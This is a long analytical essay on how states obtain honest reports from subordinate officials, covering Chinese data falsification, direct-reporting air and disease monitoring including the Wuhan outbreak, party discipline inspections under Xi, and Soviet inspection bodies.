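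The evidence on deterrence is much worse. In *Investigating the "Fake Rectification" Behind False Numbers*, a commentary in the party's own *People's Daily*, Zhang (2026) complains that some local governments respond to exposure by pretending to fix the problem. Superiors in Fujian had already issued instructions and named offenders, but Changtai district's industrial output figures were still wrong by 28 percent in the first five months of 2026. Some places with false data had even received rewards.

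CCTV News's *2025 Audit Report Released* (2026) reports that authorities had disciplined more than 3,690 people by the end of April 2026 over problems from the previous year's audit, but that number covers every kind of financial misconduct across the country. An official with a one in 50 chance of being caught would be deterred only if the punishment were more than 50 times as bad as the promotion is good. Many officials risk more by reporting honestly and coming last in the monthly ranking than by falsifying their figures.

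New rules also put some of the pressure on firms, even when local officials have told them to lie. CCTV News's *Statistics Bureau Publishes Revised Rules on Dishonest Firms* (2026) explains that since December 1, 2026, firms that seriously falsify data can be kept on the statistics bureau's public register for up to three years, instead of one. This might deter a firm from lying on its own initiative, but it does less to deter a retailer in Qing county whose local government has told it to lie, because the retailer has to go on doing business there.

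Reviews sometimes fail to detect even simple fraud. In 2024, officials in a district of Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, knew that workers had already replaced the gas pipes in 15 housing compounds. They let companies forge the paperwork for a new project to replace the same pipes, and the district won 39 million yuan in special state funds. City and district departments approved the application without noticing the forgeries. The project then went through public bidding and an investment review, but the reviewers never visited the compounds. In September 2025, officials paid out 22 million yuan to keep up with a spending target.

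## Automatic reporting that bypasses local officials

Local officials can falsify a figure only if they handle it. Since the early 2000s, China's government has tried to prevent falsification by having some measurements sent straight to Beijing. This largely worked for air pollution, but the system for infectious disease failed in the emergency it was meant for.

### Air monitors that report to Beijing

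Beijing averages the readings from a city's ground monitoring stations to judge how much the city has reduced pollution, according to a research bulletin from HKUST (2025), a Hong Kong university. Local environmental staff used to collect and report these readings. In the early 2010s, the government began switching cities to automated monitors that send readings directly to Beijing.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and after each switch to automated monitoring. Across 654 of these comparisons, reported PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across) rose immediately by 35 percent and stayed higher. Automating a monitor does not make the air dirtier, and because cities switched on different days, a dust storm or a new national policy could not explain a jump in all of them.

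If the new readings were right, the old ones had shown only about 74 percent of the true level (1 ÷ 1.35). Trends that span the switch are misleading. A city whose air became 20 percent cleaner would have reported an 8 percent increase in pollution, because 0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08. Trends within the older data could still be correct if officials had always understated pollution by the same share. Nove made a similar argument about Soviet output.

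The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that the estimated change was positive in more than 70 percent of cities and averaged 28.2 micrograms per cubic meter, and concludes that manipulation was widespread. But only 33 of the positive estimates were statistically significant on their own, so the study is better evidence about the country than about any particular city. New instruments that read higher than the old ones could also explain some of the jump, but they should have raised readings almost everywhere, and readings did not rise in a sizable minority of cities.

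After the switch to automatic monitors, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters. They could respond to the readings because the government publishes them. This means the monitors allow outside scrutiny as well as internal reporting. Residents can compare the readings with what they see from the window, and economists outside the environment ministry can check them.

### Cotton yarn and a water truck

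Officials who cannot edit a monitor's data can still block its air inlet. In February 2016, an air monitoring station in the Chang'an district of Xi'an was moved to a university roof. The environment ministry controlled the station, paid a Wuhan company to maintain it, and barred local staff from entering. During the move, a district official named Li got a key and memorized the password. Li and several others then stuffed cotton yarn into the sampling machines, according to a summary of the court case by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. Another official, He Min, knew about this and asked only that the pollution index come down.

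The national monitoring center noticed unusually low figures during a routine audit on March 5. The court compared the station's PM10 readings with those of its neighbors:

| Time | Chang'an station | Nearby stations |
|---|---|---|
| March 5, 7 p.m. | 361 | 316 |
| March 5, 10 p.m. | 213 | 361 |
| March 6, 4 p.m. | 188 | 318 |
| March 6, 5 p.m. | 426 | 310 |
| March 6, 7 p.m. | 309 | 304 |

The reading more than doubled in an hour on March 6, presumably because someone had taken the yarn out. Two of the group deleted surveillance footage, and the tampering went on until June, according to the court. The false readings had already gone into the ministry's ranking of 74 cities and a report to China's cabinet. In 2017 the court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

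Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that the head of the environmental bureau in Yanliang, another district of Xi'an, went to prison for using cotton balls in the same way. Elsewhere, officials used a water truck to clean the air around the machine instead of tampering with it. *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (Li, 2018) reports that the driver was fired and that the ministry admitted its punishments for such interference were not effective enough.

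Spraying is harder to detect than yarn because the monitor correctly measures air that is cleaner than the rest of the city's. Both tricks are harder to detect when they change the readings only slightly. Huge swings that did not appear at 12 other stations in the city exposed the Xi'an group, and a group that had lowered readings by 10 percent every day might have lasted much longer. Still, faking a reading now required breaking into a locked station or sending out a truck, and the reported increase in pollution lasted, so most cities evidently did not find a way to bring the figures back down.

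### The network built after SARS

SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, emerged in southern China in late 2002. Local leaders were reluctant to share bad news, and reports reached Beijing slowly. In April 2003 a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, told foreign media that the authorities were concealing hundreds of cases.

The government responded with an online network through which hospitals could report directly to Beijing. According to *For Whom the Warning System Tolls* (Liu, 2021), disease control offices at every level, including the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) in the capital, would see a hospital's entry at the same time. More than five cases of unexplained pneumonia in one area would automatically trigger an investigation. By the end of 2011, the network covered 98 percent of medical institutions at county level and above.

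It covered 39 known diseases and, as a precaution against another SARS, pneumonia of unknown cause. It worked fairly well for known diseases. Evaluations between 2005 and 2015 found that hospitals failed to report 4 to 23 percent of cases. In November 2019, China CDC warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases.

Unexplained pneumonia was harder because a doctor had to recognize it. *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems* lists the five criteria: a fever of at least 38°C, signs of pneumonia on an X-ray, a normal or low white blood cell count, no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics, and no other diagnosis that explained the illness. Doctors could decide how much testing the last criterion required.

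The doctor then had to convince a supervisor, who had to convince the department director, who decided whether to consult a committee of the hospital's experts. Only the committee could enter the case into the network, so the "direct" system required several approvals before anyone could report the diseases that most worried its designers.

This chain kept the number of reported cases manageable. During an outbreak of H7N9 bird flu in 2013, the authorities let doctors skip the committee. Doctors reported 1,118 cases in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years, a more than hundredfold increase in the weekly rate. Laboratories and investigators could not keep up, so the authorities brought the committee back.

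In *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested how well the procedure worked in ordinary times. For three months in 2016, trained officers at two hospitals in Anhui province checked the records of 2,619 patients admitted with acute respiratory infections. Of these, 335 met the definition of unexplained pneumonia, but the hospitals had reported none of them to the national network.

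Doctors interviewed about these cases said 76 percent of the time that they had not known the system existed. National training had stopped in 2008. One doctor did report a patient, and the case passed every stage up to the local disease control center, but when the flu test came back negative, nobody entered it in the national network. The system was meant to detect new viruses, so a negative test for known ones should have made the case more important to report.

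The study appeared in September 2019, three months before the outbreak in Wuhan. Feng Zijian, a deputy director of China CDC, co-wrote it. That March, the agency's director, Gao Fu, had said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again, because the surveillance network was so good.

### What happened in Wuhan

On December 12, 2019, a stallholder from Wuhan's Huanan seafood market visited a small, mainly psychiatric hospital 200 meters away. The doctor later told Wu Jing and Wang Chen, reporters for a Chinese health news outlet, that the patient had a dry cough but no fever, and was worried because seven or eight workers at the next stall had had high fevers for days. Without a fever, the patient did not meet the official case definition, even though the news of the sick workers was the kind of warning the reporting network needed.

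By December 27, doctors at several Wuhan hospitals had noticed something unusual and reported it to local disease control centers, according to *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), adapted from Dali Yang's book *Wuhan*. The same day, a private laboratory in Guangzhou identified a new coronavirus in a patient's sample. On December 29, one hospital told the city and provincial health commissions about seven cases. Three of the patients belonged to one family and had no known link to the market.

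The local centers had counted 25 cases by December 30, five times the number that should have triggered an investigation, but nobody had entered them in the national network. The New York Times' *China Created a Fail-Safe System to Track Contagions. It Failed* (2020) found that hospitals had got used to letting local health officials decide whether to report troublesome infections, apparently to avoid embarrassing local leaders.

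That day, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices asking for information about cases and demanding secrecy. Somebody leaked the notices, and Gao, the director of China CDC, saw them in online group chats that evening and phoned the head of Wuhan's disease control center, as Yang recounted in Good Authority's *China’s early warning system didn’t work on covid-19. Here’s the story* (2020). Xinhua's Liao Jun used the same leaked notices for her secret report. Just before midnight, the international disease mailing list ProMED sent out an alert, *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), based on a machine translation of a Chinese news story. Gao had thus learned about the outbreak only hours before ProMED's subscribers abroad.

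Experts from Beijing arrived on December 31, but cases still did not go through the network as intended. On January 3, a district official told the doctor who handled reports at Wuhan Central Hospital that "we should report only after superiors had notified us". From that day, the city counted only patients who had been to the market or had close contact with someone who had. An emergency doctor told China Youth Daily that managers at one leading hospital passed on the reporting criteria to department heads by word of mouth.

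The market rule also hid the most important fact about the virus, that it spread between people. The rule excluded patients with no link to the market, who would have been the best evidence of this. The small hospital near the market found infections among its own staff in early January but did not report them because the staff had not been to the market. Officials could then say truthfully that their confirmed cases were linked to the market.

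On January 9, another hospital entered two cases directly in the national network. The system confirmed receipt, but the cases then disappeared. Yang does not identify who removed them. The next day, visiting experts asked the city to announce more than 100 suspected cases as well as the 41 that laboratories had confirmed, according to a doctor at the meeting who later spoke to Liu. The city announced 41 and kept to that number until the province's annual political meetings ended. On January 20, the public was told that the virus spread between people, and Wuhan went into lockdown three days later.

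Doctors were reprimanded for warning one another. Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, circled the word "SARS" on a laboratory report and sent it to colleagues. The hospital's disciplinary office rebuked her. Police made Li Wenliang, an eye doctor there who passed the warning on, sign a statement promising not to spread rumors. He died of the disease in February.

### Politics, ignorance or misjudgment

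Yang thinks Wuhan's health officials deliberately avoided the network so that they could handle the outbreak within the province. The January 3 instruction is strong evidence that officials controlled what hospitals reported, but it cannot explain why hospitals reported nothing in mid-December, before those officials knew there was anything to hide. A simpler explanation for those weeks is that hospitals may simply not have been reporting, since the Anhui study found two hospitals that had reported nothing even without an outbreak or scandal. *Infectious Diseases, Urbanization and Climate Change* adds that doctors gain nothing directly from reporting a disease.

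Michael Swaine, a specialist in Chinese security policy, points out that the first expert teams from Beijing also failed to see how serious the outbreak was. The local failure to use the network after December 27 caused a delay of about three days, but the teams from Beijing had been in Wuhan for nearly three weeks by January 20. That longer delay might have followed even if the first alert had worked perfectly.

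Local officials contributed to that delay too. Zeng Guang, an epidemiologist from Beijing, said they told him on January 9 that none of hundreds of close contacts had fallen ill. But the central authorities also kept quiet. On January 1, a National Health Commission official told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release its data, and on January 15 China CDC raised its emergency response to the highest level without announcing it. Yang's book allows for several causes, which Ran's review, *Wuhan*, summarizes as political structure, bureaucratic process and cognitive bias.

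Some of the contrast with air pollution may come from what is being measured. An air monitor measures a known quantity every hour, and nobody has to decide whether the air looks suspicious. If the monitor stops transmitting, technicians can see the gap. But when a hospital reports nothing, officials in Beijing can't tell whether it has no cases of a new disease or has missed them. Meters for electricity or computing power have the same advantage as air monitors.

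Hospitals failed to report at most 23 percent of cases of known diseases in the national evaluations, but they reported none of the 335 cases of unexplained pneumonia in Anhui. Both kinds of report used the same disease network in the same political system, so whether a report requires judgment seems to matter a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because the law required doctors to report the known diseases, and many doctors had never been trained on the unexplained ones.

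Judgment is only part of the explanation, because doctors had already recognized and entered the two cases that vanished on January 9. Control over the people who report also matters. The environment ministry ran its own stations and hired outsiders to maintain them, while Wuhan's hospitals and disease control centers answered to local authorities. Auditors could also compare an air monitor's readings with those of nearby monitors measuring much the same air.

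### Repairs since 2020

Dali Yang's *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026) describes extensive changes, most made after China abandoned its "zero-Covid" policy in December 2022. A revised infectious disease law, in effect since September 2025, lets officials impose the strictest controls on an outbreak before anyone knows the cause. A second law, in force since November 2025, protects people from liability for reporting emergencies. The government also created a national disease control administration in 2021, although local branches were not all in place until 2024.

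New surveillance rules from December 2025 make disease reporting more like pollution monitoring. Hospitals must track the number of visits to fever clinics, and the authorities also watch online drug sales, pathogens in animals and public discussion on the internet. A computer can count these without waiting for a doctor to become suspicious, but the counts will probably reveal an outbreak only after it has grown. The 25 patients known in Wuhan on December 30, 2019 would hardly have shown up in the winter fever figures of a city of 11 million.

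The system still needs an alert doctor to notice the first few cases. In February 2026, the authorities announced rewards for the first person or institution to report a major outbreak, and they now take tips from the public through hotlines and WeChat. These changes give doctors a reason to report and more ways to do it, but they could also bring back the false alarms that overwhelmed laboratories in 2013.

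Yang expects China to handle the next outbreak better than it handled Wuhan, but is least confident about the first uncertain days. The new laws forbid officials to conceal cases or interfere with reports. But the disease control administration must still uphold the party's leadership, and local officials may still suffer for raising a false alarm.

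## Party discipline inspection in China under Xi Jinping

To deal with secretive officials, Beijing also sends investigators who do not work for them. The party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) heads this system, which includes thousands of lower commissions. Its head, Li Xi, reported in January 2026 that discipline bodies had opened 1.012 million cases and punished 983,000 people in 2025. The Institute of Physics, CAS (2026), a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published the full text of his report in a newsletter that circulates party discipline news to its staff.

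A Xinhua reporter can only ask a director for documents. A discipline inspector can demand them and can end the director's career.

### Commissions, resident teams and detention

Every province, city and county has a discipline commission. For decades each answered mainly to the party committee at its own level, so a county commission that wanted to investigate the county party secretary had to work under that secretary. Li's report acknowledges that the problem persists, describing supervision from above as too distant, by colleagues as too soft, and from below as too difficult.

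The party changed the lines of command in November 2013. A local commission must now report leads and cases to the commission above it as well as to the local party committee, and the higher commission has the main say in nominating the local commission's leaders. Once the local commission has reported a lead upward, the party secretary can no longer suppress it just by telling the commission to drop it. The staff still live and work among the people they investigate, so the CCDI has been moving the deputy heads of city and county commissions elsewhere to weaken local ties.

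Ministries and large state firms have resident teams of discipline officials, who work inside the institution but answer to the CCDI. In 2025 the CCDI finished placing them in all the firms whose leaders Beijing appoints, and provinces began trying them in their own universities and companies. The teams also follow up on other inspectors' work. In April 2026, the resident team at the Ministry of Civil Affairs attended a meeting where the statistics bureau criticized the ministry over its data (China Information News, 2026). A resident team can learn far more about a ministry than visiting inspectors can, but it has to get along with the ministry's leaders every day.

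In March 2018, China's legislature created the National Supervisory Commission, which extended the system from party members to everyone who exercises public power, including managers of state firms and public universities. The commission shares its offices and staff with the CCDI. Its investigators can hold a suspect for three months without charge or a lawyer, then extend the detention by another three. Since June 2025, they have been able to add two more months in the most serious cases. Commissions across the country detained 47,000 people in 2025, roughly one for every 22 cases, and another 26,000 people turned themselves in.

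Detention is an effective way to get names. A businessman held for three months in a guarded room has a strong reason to tell investigators which officials he bribed, but also some reason to name officials he did not bribe.

The commissions also investigate their own officials. In 2025 they received more than 40,200 reports about discipline officials, opened 4,119 cases and punished 3,763 people, according to *China's disciplinary bodies penalize over 3,700 staff in 2025* (Yang, 2026). That is about one case for every ten reports, and outsiders cannot check the reports that didn't lead to a case.

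### A central inspection tour, from April to October 2026

In a central inspection tour, Beijing sends a temporary team to supplement these permanent bodies. The party tries to inspect every province, ministry, major state firm and leading university at least once in each five-year term of its Central Committee. From 2013 to 2017, central teams completed 12 rounds and inspected 277 party organizations. Under the next Central Committee, they inspected 282. Under the present one, they have covered all the provinces, and their seventh round, in 2026, shows how a tour works.

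Li launched the round on April 8, according to Xinhua's *China's anti-graft chief stresses high-quality disciplinary inspection for sound five-year plan launch* (2026). It covered the party organizations of 36 central bodies. All fifteen inspection teams were in place by April 18, according to CCTV News. Since 2013, the CCDI has appointed each team leader for only one tour and has changed which team goes where, so that leaders have little time to make friends or collect favors. However, any ministry that has not yet been inspected knows that inspectors will arrive before the term ends, which makes the inspection less of a surprise.

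At each body, inspectors interview officials one at a time, read files and minutes, and visit subordinate offices. They also set up a telephone line and a mailbox for tips. A visit lasts one and a half or two and a half months, depending on its type, according to China Daily's report on the first round in 2023.

Inspectors pass leads about individual officials to the CCDI and the party's Organization Department rather than trying cases themselves, and they report on the institution to the leading group that runs the tours. Li promises in his report that headquarters will review these documents more strictly, so that every problem listed is supported by facts, a policy that was breached and a person responsible for the breach. This protects officials from gossip, but it would also make it hard to include a concern that involves no broken rule, such as an engineer's feeling that a machine is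 less safe than its designers think.

Xi heard the results of the seventh round himself. The reporting chain is very short by Chinese standards: a clerk's complaint about a minister could in principle reach the country's leader through the inspection team and the leading group, without passing through any office the minister controls. However, a briefing on 36 institutions may leave out much of the detail.

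On October 25, Xinhua reported that the teams had given each body its feedback, more than six months after they arrived. The announcement does not describe a single problem at any of the 36. It says that the head of each body must lead the "rectification", the party's term for fixing what inspectors have found, and that anyone who fakes it will be punished. The threat is necessary because the leaders who correct the problems are often the ones who caused them, and reports of successful rectification are easy to falsify. Inspectors sometimes return to check, as they did at centrally managed firms in 2025.

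### A million cases a year

The number of people punished rose from 889,000 in 2024 to 983,000 in 2025. Cao (2026), in *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*, reported that investigations of officials at provincial or ministerial level rose by 42, to 115. Dong and Sun (2026), in *Discipline Bodies Punished 680,000 People in the First Three Quarters*, reported that discipline bodies opened 800,000 cases and punished 680,000 people in the first nine months of 2026. If that rate continues, about 907,000 people will be punished in 2026, somewhat fewer than in 2025.

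Most of these people have little power:

| Rank | People punished, January–September 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial or ministerial | 105 | 0.02% |
| Bureau | 3,680 | 0.5% |
| County | 28,000 | 4% |
| Township | 92,000 | 14% |
| Ordinary officials | 89,000 | 13% |
| Villagers, company staff and others | 467,000 | 69% |

The consequences are also mostly mild. Discipline bodies sort their responses into four grades, and they recorded 1.385 million responses in those nine months. Half were in the lowest grade, which covers warnings and criticism, and only 4 percent were in the highest, for suspected crimes. A commentator quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Communist Party Disciplines 105 Senior Officials in Three Quarters* (2026) called the effort a mass campaign inside the party. The numbers fit that description, though even low-level corruption, such as village accountants skimming subsidies,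 harms the people nearby.

The risk is far greater near the top. Li reported that in 2025 the CCDI investigated 181 centrally managed officials, meaning those Beijing itself appoints. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) puts their total at roughly 3,000, so about 6 percent came under investigation that year. At that rate, a group of such officials would lose about a quarter of its members to investigators in five years.

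The public learned about only some of these cases. China Daily (2026) counted 65 centrally managed officials whom the watchdogs' website had named as under investigation in 2025. The website had not by then announced the other 116 in Li's total. Because the party chooses which cases to announce, researchers who rely on public announcements may see only the third or so of senior cases that it has chosen to disclose.

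### What the tours changed

Case numbers rise when inspectors work harder as well as when officials steal more, so they cannot show whether corruption has fallen. *Busting the "Princelings"* (2019), by Ting Chen and James Kai-sing Kung, uses a better measure, the prices firms paid for land that only local governments could sell. In more than a million sales between 2004 and 2016, firms with ties to members of the Politburo paid 55 to 60 percent less than other buyers. Provincial party secretaries who gave these discounts were 23 percent more likely to win promotion to national office.

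The economists then compared sales of neighboring plots, for example within 500 meters of each other, so that location could not explain differences in price. By their measure, corruption fell by 31.5 to 42.6 percent in provinces that central inspectors had targeted or where Xi had installed a new party secretary. This is good evidence that the campaign changed officials' behavior, though well-connected buyers kept part of their discount. Central teams had visited every province by the end of 2014, so the comparison depends on when they arrived. Other policies that reached the same provinces at the same time could account for some of the fall.

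The tours have also produced information that was new to Beijing. The CCDI told the party congress in 2017 that more than 60 percent of the leads in its own cases had come from the tours. The CCDI runs the tours, so the figure is self-reported, but it is plausible because a team that collects tips in one ministry for two months should hear things that staff at a distant headquarters do not.

Land sales suit this kind of inspection because the price, the buyer and the plot are all on record. An inspector needs no special training to see that one firm paid half as much for its land as the firm next door.

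### Complaints that stopped at the prefecture

Discipline commissions need complaints, and officials who answer to local leaders still do much of the country's complaint monitoring. Propaganda departments, for example, monitor citizens' online complaints and report them to the level above. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen 2018) examines what such officials leave out, using a propaganda department's email archive that was leaked in December 2014. The department belongs to a prefecture in south central China that Pan and Chen call J. Prefecture.

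The archive held 2,768 emails. Using hand coding and machine learning, Pan and Chen found 643 monitoring reports with details of 3,423 complaints from 2012 to 2014. Some reports went to the provincial authorities and others circulated only inside the prefecture, so the researchers could see which complaints local officials thought important enough to record but did not pass on. Studies based on the archives of a higher level of government can't do this, because concealed complaints never reach them.

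Complaints that accused the prefecture government of embezzlement, graft or violence were less likely to reach the province than complaints about pollution or schools. Accusations against a county were also less likely to reach the province if the county's leaders shared a workplace or birthplace with prefecture leaders. A provincial leader who read these reports would have learned about real corruption, but the selection made the prefecture leaders' rivals and strangers look worse than their associates.

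Pan and Chen also considered the innocent explanation that local staff thought some complaints unreliable or too minor to pass on to their superiors (Stanford News, 2018). They checked this against the emails and the original posts, and concluded that officials were systematically hiding wrongdoing. The study covers one prefecture, and nobody verified the accusations. By December 2016, Xi's campaign had not implicated any of the prefecture-level officials whom citizens had accused, either because the accusations were false or because the concealment worked.

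Leaving complaints out of a report is safer than falsifying it. A local propaganda department that sends the province regular reports full of genuine complaints has done its job on paper, and a discipline inspector would have to find the missing complaints to prove otherwise. The prefecture's party leaders, not the provincial propaganda department, decided whether the local department's head would be promoted. The 2013 reform tried to end this dependence on local party leaders for discipline commissions, but it remained for propaganda departments.

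Most of the hidden complaints were still on public websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. Provincial officials could have read them, but they relied on reports from lower officials. This limits Dimitrov's argument that complaints inform communist rulers well. In J. Prefecture, complaints about schools or dirty air reached higher officials, but complaints that threatened the people forwarding them often did not.

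### Fear of inspectors

Officials can also avoid inspectors by doing as little as possible. The communiqué of the CCDI's January 2026 meeting criticizes "waiting-and-watching and inaction" when changes of leadership are near, as translated by trackingpeoplesdaily in *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection*.

Erik Wang's *Frightened Mandarins* (2022) found that local bureaucrats proposed fewer land development projects after corruption investigations. Officials take bribes most often in land deals, so some of the missing projects may have been corrupt. But honest officials also have reason to hold back, because an investigator can question every signature on a project that goes ahead.

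Beijing has responded by punishing passivity. In 2025 discipline bodies handled 141,000 cases of "formalism and bureaucratism", a category that includes going through the motions, and held 39,000 leading officials to account for failing in their duties. Some scholars regard the inaction as everyday resistance to Xi's concentration of power, and argue that sending more inspectors to overcome it has made it worse. Officials now risk punishment whether they act or not, so their safest course is to look busy on whatever the latest instructions mention.

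Inaction has causes besides fear. Many local governments are short of money, and an official who cannot pay for a road will not propose one.

Fear of inspectors gives officials reasons both to report bad news and to withhold it. Concealment becomes more dangerous because a resident or visiting team may discover it. But a written warning is evidence of what its author knew and when. A laboratory director who reports a hazard in March and has not fixed it by June has documented his own failure. If he had never put it in writing, he could say that nobody told him. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely inspectors are to discover the hazard on their own. They have a good chance of finding a hidden bank account, but much less chance of finding a subtle design fault.

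### Corruption or faction

Outsiders have argued since 2013 about whether Xi's investigators choose their targets for corruption or for belonging to the wrong group. History supports the second view, since leaders before Xi used the commissions to discipline subordinates and even to purge opponents, according to *Reinforcing the Power of China's Commission for Discipline Inspection*. The paper adds that under Xi the commissions have focused on matters he cares about and on people who disobey him. The party is fairly open about this political role. Inspection rules revised in 2024 make protecting Xi's authority and his status as the party's core the inspectors' "fundamental task", according to the South China Morning Post's *China revamps discipline inspection rules*. In its January 2026 communiqué, the CCDI promised to eliminate "two-faced people", meaning officials who profess loyalty but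 privately think otherwise.

The campaign's size is evidence that it is more than a purge of rivals, since it has extended to 467,000 villagers and company employees with whom Xi has no factional quarrel. The land study found that the campaign reduced real corruption, which a purge aimed only at rivals would not necessarily have done. The purges have also reached generals whom Xi promoted himself, including officers involved in weapons procurement.

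Peter Lorentzen and Xi Lu tested both views in *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (2018). They traced which officials had personal ties to members of the Politburo Standing Committee and which came under investigation. Ties to Xi seemed to protect people. Ties to the other six members gave no special protection, which counts against the idea of a bargain among factions. Promotions had followed merit less closely in the provinces that investigators later singled out than elsewhere, which suggests that investigators went where jobs were for sale. The results cover the campaign's early years, and Xi's associates have since lost some of that protection, at least in the army.

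The two explanations are compatible. Suppose 60 of 100 senior officials have taken bribes and investigators have time for six. They could pick all six from one faction, and every conviction would still be sound. Researchers can therefore learn little from proof of guilt about why investigators chose those six and left the other 54 alone. They cannot settle the question by counting names either, because 116 of the senior cases in 2025 are missing from the public list.

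Whether investigators pursue disloyalty as well as theft matters to an official with bad news. An honest scientist who criticizes a favored project has nothing to fear from investigators who pursue only theft. But if they also pursue disloyalty, they could see criticism of a project that Xi has endorsed as the first sign of a two-faced person.

### What inspectors look for in laboratories

Inspectors have spent a good deal of time in science and technology bodies. In 2014, when the CCDI was still publishing findings for individual institutions, a central team reported that Fudan University in Shanghai managed its research funds chaotically and had broken rules when building a new campus.

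The biggest technology case involved the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which had raised more than 300 billion yuan since 2014 to reduce China's dependence on foreign chips. In July 2022, eight years after the fund began, the authorities announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, who ran it, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that managed its money. They also investigated Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company that the fund had backed. In 2025, a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other crimes. The investigations followed the collapse of several expensive chip projects, so the leadership may have been as angry about the failure to meet its goals as about the corruption.

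Discipline work at an ordinary research institute is more mundane. The August 2026 newsletter of the Institute of Physics, CAS, covers warning meetings for staff, honest use of research funds, and the penalties for changing one's route or returning late from a private trip abroad. Its March issue reprints the science ministry's misconduct rules, which list offenses by institutes that include cheating in applications, illegally subcontracting research, covering up for staff, and failing to report "major matters" on time. The last could apply to an institute that hid a dangerous result, but the rule does not define "major."

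The current round of central inspections covers the Education Ministry and 31 leading universities, many of which have large research laboratories. CCTV News reports that 15 inspection teams will stay for about two months and take complaints until December 21, 2026. They mainly want complaints about the universities' leaders and the heads of the units directly below them, especially about breaches of political, organizational, financial and personal discipline. A graduate student who thinks an experiment is unsafe could write to them, but would have to present the danger as somebody's misconduct.

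The teams are instructed to check how well universities prevent and defuse risks. Xinhua's *CPC launches new round of disciplinary inspection* (2024) reports a similar order about "major risks" for the teams that entered 34 central departments in November 2024. Neither announcement defines "risk". In Chinese official language the word often refers to debt, unrest or threats to the party's control, but it could also cover a laboratory accident.

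Inspectors have come closest to policing physical hazards in workplace safety, which Li listed among the fields where they had pursued corruption in 2025. If an official takes money to approve an unsafe mine, a discipline inspector can catch him by tracing the payment, without knowing anything about mining. This method fails when everyone involved is honest but the design is flawed.

The known findings at science and technology bodies concern graft, political loyalty and unfulfilled plans, and none concerns a dangerous experiment or an unsafe machine. This is only moderately strong evidence that inspectors ignore technical danger, because the party would probably keep any finding of danger secret, and the latest public notices give no findings at all. But the complaint lines, the rules on evidence and the inspectors' training also suggest that inspectors ignore it.

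Beijing set up separate inspection tours to look for physical harm. Central environmental inspection teams, each led by an official of provincial or ministerial rank, spend about a month in a province or state company looking for pollution. They can take samples from a river, and nearby residents can tell them when the water changed color.

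## Soviet inspection bodies from Lenin to Gorbachev

The Soviet Union, like China, long had trouble with inspectors who depended on the officials they inspected. Soviet leaders redesigned their inspection bodies in 1923, 1934, 1940, 1962 and 1965, usually because local officials had gained control of the existing bodies or because those bodies had become too powerful.

| Body | Who chose the inspectors | What it could do | Whom it answered to |
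|---|---|---|---|
| Rabkrin, 1920–34, joined from 1923 to the party's Central Control Commission | Moscow at the top, in practice local party committees below | Examine state offices; through the party commission, expel party members | The government and the party congress |
| Party Control Commission, from 1934 | Party headquarters | Investigate and expel party members; until 1936, give orders to district party committees | Central Committee |
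| Ministry of State Control, 1940–57 | The government | Check money and stocks, discipline officials, refer cases to prosecutors | The government |
| Party-State Control Committee, 1962–65 | Party and government together | Inspect, punish and dismiss throughout the economy and administration | Central Committee and the government |
| People's Control Committee, from 1965 | The state for senior posts, workplace meetings for volunteers | Inspect, fine, order corrections | The government, under party guidance |

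### Lenin's inspectors

Lenin founded the Workers' and Peasants' Inspectorate, or Rabkrin, in February 1920 to check on state offices. He wanted it to improve their work more than to catch offenders, which he considered the courts' job. He explained this in *Tasks of the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection*, a 1921 note that *Pravda* published in 1927.

In *Better Fewer, But Better* (1923), one of his last articles, Lenin wrote that Rabkrin "does not at present enjoy the slightest authority" and that no institution was worse organized. Stalin had headed it until 1922.

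Lenin had proposed a remedy in January 1923, in *How We Should Reorganise the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection*. He wanted to cut Rabkrin's staff to 300 or 400 well-paid people who had passed tests, and to join it to the Central Control Commission, which policed party members. The commission would gain 75 to 100 new members, all workers and peasants, with the same rights as members of the Central Committee. Some would attend every Politburo meeting and check its documents. No one, including the General Secretary, Stalin, was to use his authority to stop them from asking questions.

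The party merged the two bodies that year, but Stalin's allies soon controlled the commission. According to Getty's *Pragmatists and Puritans* (1997), it was supposed to be neutral in political disputes, but it met jointly with the Central Committee 13 times in the 1920s, and Stalin's faction used the commission's votes to enlarge its majorities against his opponents. Lenin had proposed joint meetings himself, partly to reduce the influence of personalities.

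Outside Moscow, the commissions fell under the control of the people they were supposed to check. Local party organizations elected the commissions' members, which in practice let party secretaries choose their own inspectors. E. A. Rees's history of Rabkrin, which Getty quotes, describes the commissions by the late 1920s as "institutions running errands" for party committees. The party and state inspectors of the Western Region, around Smolensk, still processed more than 29,000 complaints in 1933, but a secretary who controlled the local commission could direct its investigations away from friends and toward opponents.

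### Moscow's agents in the provinces

At the party congress of 1934, Stalin complained that provincial leaders acted as if Moscow's decisions had been written for fools. He replaced the merged party and state inspectorate with a Soviet Control Commission for the government and a Party Control Commission for the party. The party commission's regional agents owed their jobs to Moscow and answered only to it. They could attend any party meeting in the country and give binding orders to district party committees and to state and economic bodies.

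Soviet inspectors found that local officials protected one another. An agent in Ukraine reported that the director of a state farm had sold 450 of its pigs without permission. The commission asked what the district authorities thought of the sale and learned that the party committee, the local government and the prosecutor had all received pigs.

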